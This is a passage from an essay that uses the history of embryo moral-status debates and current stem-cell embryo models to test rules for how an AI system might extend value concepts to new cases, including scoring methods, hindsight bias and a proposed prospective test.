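A fairer test is whether the rules flagged the cases on which later reasoners disagreed. The three keys differ on days 1, 5, 16 and 60 and week 17, and match on week 24. The rules flagged all five disputed cases and raised no false alarms. However, this perfect result was certain, because the earliest and latest keys coincide with the earliest and latest criteria. A system that flagged everything would also have caught all five, with only one false alarm. Adding more cases on which everybody agrees, such as an unfertilized egg or a fetus at week 36,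 would make it easier to distinguish rules that detect disagreement from rules that flag cases indiscriminately.

| Rule | Disputed cases flagged | Cases left unanswered | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splintering detection, no vocabulary chosen | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeping every extension | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asking the principal | 5 of 5 | 0 | 2 or 3 |

To compare an unanswered case with a wrong answer, we have to give the unanswered case some credit c between 0 and 1. A rule that answers only week 24 then scores 1 + 5c. On the fourteen-day key, it beats caution about "ensouled" if c is above 0.4 and caution about "not a homicide to destroy" if c is above 0.6. A coin toss would earn half a point per case on average, so if c is 0.5, not answering is as good as guessing. A research committee that can postpone an experiment might set c above 0.5, while a doctor whose patient needs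 treatment today might set it close to 0.

Asking can score 6 on any key after two or three questions if the principal already holds that key's view. That score measures how well we chose the principal, so only the number of questions is evidence about the rule.

A flag can also be correct for the wrong reason. The system flagged day 5 because the own-power criterion gave a yes and the other four gave a no. But the American Orthodox organizations that supported stem-cell research in 2001 cared about whether the embryo was in a womb, which none of the five criteria mentions. The flag would have been recorded as a success even though the system had not identified what the disagreement was about.

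### How the scores can mislead

The easiest way to get a good score is to choose the key after seeing the results. The British Act of 1990 could supply two keys. Its research limit gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, while its 24-week limit for most abortions gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Someone who wanted caution about "ensouled" to do well could cite the abortion limit and report a score of 6, instead of the 3 it gets under the research limit. Caution would score 5 under the Islamic Fiqh Council's 120 days, the only decision in the historical table that gave a date for ensoulment.

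The ranking can also reverse even if nobody's view of the embryo changes. If Parliament adopts the proposed 28-day limit, the fourteen-day key will change to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The score for caution about "ensouled" will then rise from 3 to 4, and the score for caution about "not a homicide to destroy" will fall from 4 to 3. Because the ranking depends so heavily on the key, it is weak evidence about the rules.

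Hindsight affects the list of criteria as well. There are 64 ways to answer six yes-or-no questions, yet each of the three keys exactly matches one of the five rows. That would be very unlikely if whoever wrote the list had not read the debates that produced the keys. Settled individuality is the clearest example, since it became prominent through arguments about twinning and the primitive streak. Without it, no criterion on the list matches the fourteen-day key on more than five cases. Hindsight also affects the choice of cases, because day 16 is useful mainly to someone who knows about a limit at day 14.

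Institutions can create the opinions we later count as endorsement. In *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a white paper by researchers in the field, Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026) note that people often take the markers behind the fourteen-day limit to show where an individual deserving legal protection begins. They also say that the limit deferred to people with different moral views without resolving their disagreement. Some people may therefore have formed their view because of this compromise, and now cite that view in support of it.

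The limit also influences work on things that are not embryos. *A single small molecule-based human embryo model reveals V-ATPase requirement* describes experiments in Saudi Arabia in which scientists grew embryo-like structures from stem cells. They kept the structures for no more than ten days and noted that this was consistent with the fourteen-day rule for human embryos. Counting this restraint as an independent endorsement would count the Warnock committee's judgment twice. When opinion divides along national borders, or changes soon after the law does, it may not be independent of the law.

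Finally, the test has only one historical case. Its six answers are not independent, because the date of the first yes in a nested row determines the whole row. Each key therefore adds only one date, and three dates for one concept cannot show how a rule would perform on another. The definition of death would make a good second case, since surgery and intensive care changed it within living memory. Whoever runs the comparison would need to choose the concepts before finding out which rule does well on them.

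### Endorsement and correctness

A rule could get a perfect score of 1 on a key by matching the key's mistakes. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, would treat the keys as fallible measurements. If there is a fact about when an embryo gains the status that the soul was supposed to give it, at most one key is right about all six cases.

Realists can still learn something from endorsement if later people knew more and reached their views independently. Haldane, Lee and Pasnau knew more embryology than Aquinas. But they all had the same embryology and still disagreed, so a realist would need some other reason to trust one key over the rest.

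Armstrong doubts that human values have a finished form to measure. He told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" for alignment researchers to reach. He concluded that theory can neither guarantee that alignment will work nor show that it must fail. In his writing on model splintering, he says that realists hope to discover a complete moral system and non-realists to construct one, but that nobody yet has one that an AI system could implement. He therefore prefers to study how people improve and extend the values they have.

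Scoring the rules is difficult because, as Armstrong pointed out on AXRP, whether a concept has been extended "well" is a judgment based on our values, which we also have to extend. A thirteenth-century canonist might have called a rule successful if it preserved the distinction between homicide and lesser sins. A member of the Warnock committee might have cared more about whether people with opposed views could live under the result. Scoring by later endorsement gives the later judge the final say, and nothing in the medieval verdicts justifies doing so.

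Armstrong does not require a unique answer and would accept any of a family of "adequate, and survivable" extensions. We could therefore replace the keys with a range of acceptable dates. But for embryos, people who hold different keys do not accept one another's answers. Someone who thinks that a person exists from conception will not accept a date that permits destroying day-5 embryos, so somebody would still have to decide whose judgment sets the range.

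Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, explains how people can care about an extension even if none is objectively correct. He thinks that much of philosophy is deciding how to apply our concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. In his example, there may be no single correct way to extend our present moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may still want an AI system to use our own method, simply because it is ours, even though we could not describe it very well. He suspects that the same is true of some concepts when the scientific picture changes, so that whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether people are disposed to keep using it.

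On this view, the three keys could belong to three groups with different methods, and a score of 6, 4 or 1 would measure how well a rule serves each group. Carlsmith compares asking whose philosophy an AI system should follow with asking whose values it should have. He also notes that it is often unclear whether two philosophers started with different concepts or extended the same concept differently. Haldane and Lee's dispute with Pasnau is an example, since both sides start from Aquinas's principle and each could accuse the other of changing it.

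Carlsmith says that ethics never gets the empirical feedback that a forecast does, and that we can watch a consensus form without learning whether it is right. A non-realist, who thinks there is no correct answer beyond what people care about, can still make sense of this by distinguishing the conclusions people reach by methods they accept from the ones they reach because a law, a church or a persuasive machine led them there. Institutional influence is therefore a more serious problem than a poor choice of key, because it affects whether an opinion should count as endorsement at all.

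Carlsmith also suggests that unclear cases often matter less, since whatever makes something a doubtful example of life may also make it less valuable to us. Embryos don't fit this suggestion well, because people on both sides have treated the uncertainty as a reason to care more. But he lists the personhood of the fetus among the questions that a society can get wrong, sometimes doing great harm, without permanently ruining its future. He thinks an AI system needs to be reliable on the cases it will actually face, but doesn't need to extend every concept exactly as we would.

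### Embryo models as a prospective test

We could avoid much of the hindsight by recording each rule's predictions for cases that are still unsettled. Stem-cell-based embryo models are good candidates. Scientists grow them without fertilization from pluripotent stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body and come from early embryos or reprogrammed adult cells, such as skin cells. A blastoid resembles a five- or six-day-old embryo. A gastruloid imitates parts of the third week of development, when the body's main axis and first tissues form, but it lacks the tissues that would support a pregnancy.

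Mouse embryo models are well ahead of human ones. Martinez Arias and colleagues report mouse structures equivalent to 8.5 days of development, with beating primitive hearts and the beginnings of a brain, although their anatomy is defective. Human models of the whole embryo have not developed past the earliest part of the third week, and few attempts get that far. A University of Sydney team compared blastoids from four leading methods with a map of more than 14,000 embryo cells. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Discovered a Major Problem With Lab-Grown Human Embryo Models*, none fully matched a natural embryo, and some contained many cells that matched no known embryonic type.

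Partial models are advancing quickly. *Chinese scientists reveal earliest stages of organ formation* (Du, June 2026) describes a model called the Disc-Gastruloid, which forms a region like the primitive streak without outside direction and later grows structures resembling an early neural tube and heart cavity. More than 80% of the discs continued to develop when the researchers kept them in suspension.

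The five criteria may not nest for these models. An ordinary embryo has its own power of development weeks before it has organs, but a gastruloid can begin to form a heart even though, as far as anyone knows, it could never develop into a whole fetus. Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics* notes that British experts made a similar point when they criticized the old division between "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" ones, some of which had developed advanced structures anyway.

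### What the guidance permits

In August 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) dropped that division from its guidelines. It now wants every three-dimensional human model to have a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It prohibits putting one into the uterus of a living person or animal, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive.

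National limits vary. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that Australia legally treats human blastoids as embryos and stops work on them at 14 days. France allows integrated models to reach the equivalent of 28 days, and advisers in Sweden and the Netherlands have proposed the same limit. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended judging each project separately, with an outer limit equivalent to 56 days. Kamisato and Akutsu (2026) explain in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* that Japan revised its guidelines in 2026 on the view that current models are distinct from embryos, but left room for later changes.

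Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, find the boundary unclear for partial models that reach milestones of a whole embryo, such as a head-to-tail axis. They also criticize the guidelines for not connecting limits on culture time to any stated ethical principle. This matters for the test because, without a stated reason for a limit, we cannot tell which criterion its authors accept.

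Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Christopher Gyngell and colleagues argue that no intrinsic difference justifies giving a fertilized embryo a higher moral status than a stem cell-derived embryo model. De Graeff and De Proost dispute this in *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models* (2025). BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that models share an embryo's status if they share the features that give it that status, though regulators might still have reasons to govern models and embryos differently.

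### Recording the predictions

The prospective test could start with four models. One is the blastoid of 2026. Another is a perfected blastoid, identical to a day-5 embryo except in origin, which *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* describes as the goal of some current work. The other two are imaginary. A "body model" has a human shape and the beginnings of the main organs, and a "neural model" has senses connected to a cortex but no human shape. Neither imaginary model can develop further or split in two.

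| Criterion | Blastoid of 2026 | Perfected blastoid | Body model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own power of development | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled individuality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Organ form | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Felt movement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organs needed for thought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Felt movement is 0 throughout because there is no pregnant woman to feel it. The rules now make these predictions:

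| Rule | Blastoid of 2026 | Perfected blastoid | Body model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about "ensouled" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caution about "not a homicide to destroy" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplest criterion in genetics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplest criterion in medieval anatomy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simplest criterion in neuroscience | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Splintering detection, or keeping every extension | 0 | Contested | Contested | Contested |
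| Asking the principal | 0 | Ask | Ask | Ask |

In the historical cases, caution about "ensouled" and the simplest criterion in neuroscience gave the same answers, with a yes only at week 24, but they disagree about the neural model. Three questions are also enough to identify any of the five criteria without relying on the nesting, because each criterion gives a different pattern of answers for the last three models.

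All the rules predict that nobody will see a soul, or whatever has replaced it, in the blastoid of 2026. Japan's view of current models fits this prediction, but Australia's law does not fit easily. This may be an accident of how legislators worded the definition of an embryo, or it may mean that a criterion is missing. In Progress Educational Trust's *Public perspectives on stem cell based human embryo models*, some members of the public seem to value a model because it has a beating heart, whatever kind of thing the model is, and none of the five criteria covers that view.

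The first row of the criteria table is also uncertain, because nobody is allowed to put a human model into a uterus to see whether it develops. Some researchers have proposed an indirect test, in which a human model would count as equivalent to an embryo if it developed accurately up to an agreed limit and similar models from several animal species, especially monkeys or apes, grew into fertile adults. Lewis and Holm reply that species differ too much in implantation and early development for animal results to be decisive. The predictions for the perfected blastoid should therefore be conditional on it having the power to develop, so that a factual mistake does not count against a rule.

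Before anyone collects opinions, the organizers would have to fix the criteria, the four descriptions, the credit for an unanswered case and the scoring date. They would also have to name the people whose judgments will count, preferably including some from countries with no legal limit on embryo models. Martinez Arias and colleagues want ethics committees to publish their decisions and reasons in an open register, and that register would supply much of the evidence. The organizers should deposit the predictions under seal, because publishing them could influence the committee decisions they are meant to predict.

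Suppose that in 2036 most of the chosen judges protect the perfected blastoid as they would a person and give the other three models no such protection. The simplest criterion in genetics would then score 4 out of 4, caution about "ensouled" would score 3, and caution about "not a homicide to destroy" would score 2. If the judges were also divided over the 2026 blastoid, none of the rules would have predicted that dispute, and the organizers would have to look for a criterion not on the list.
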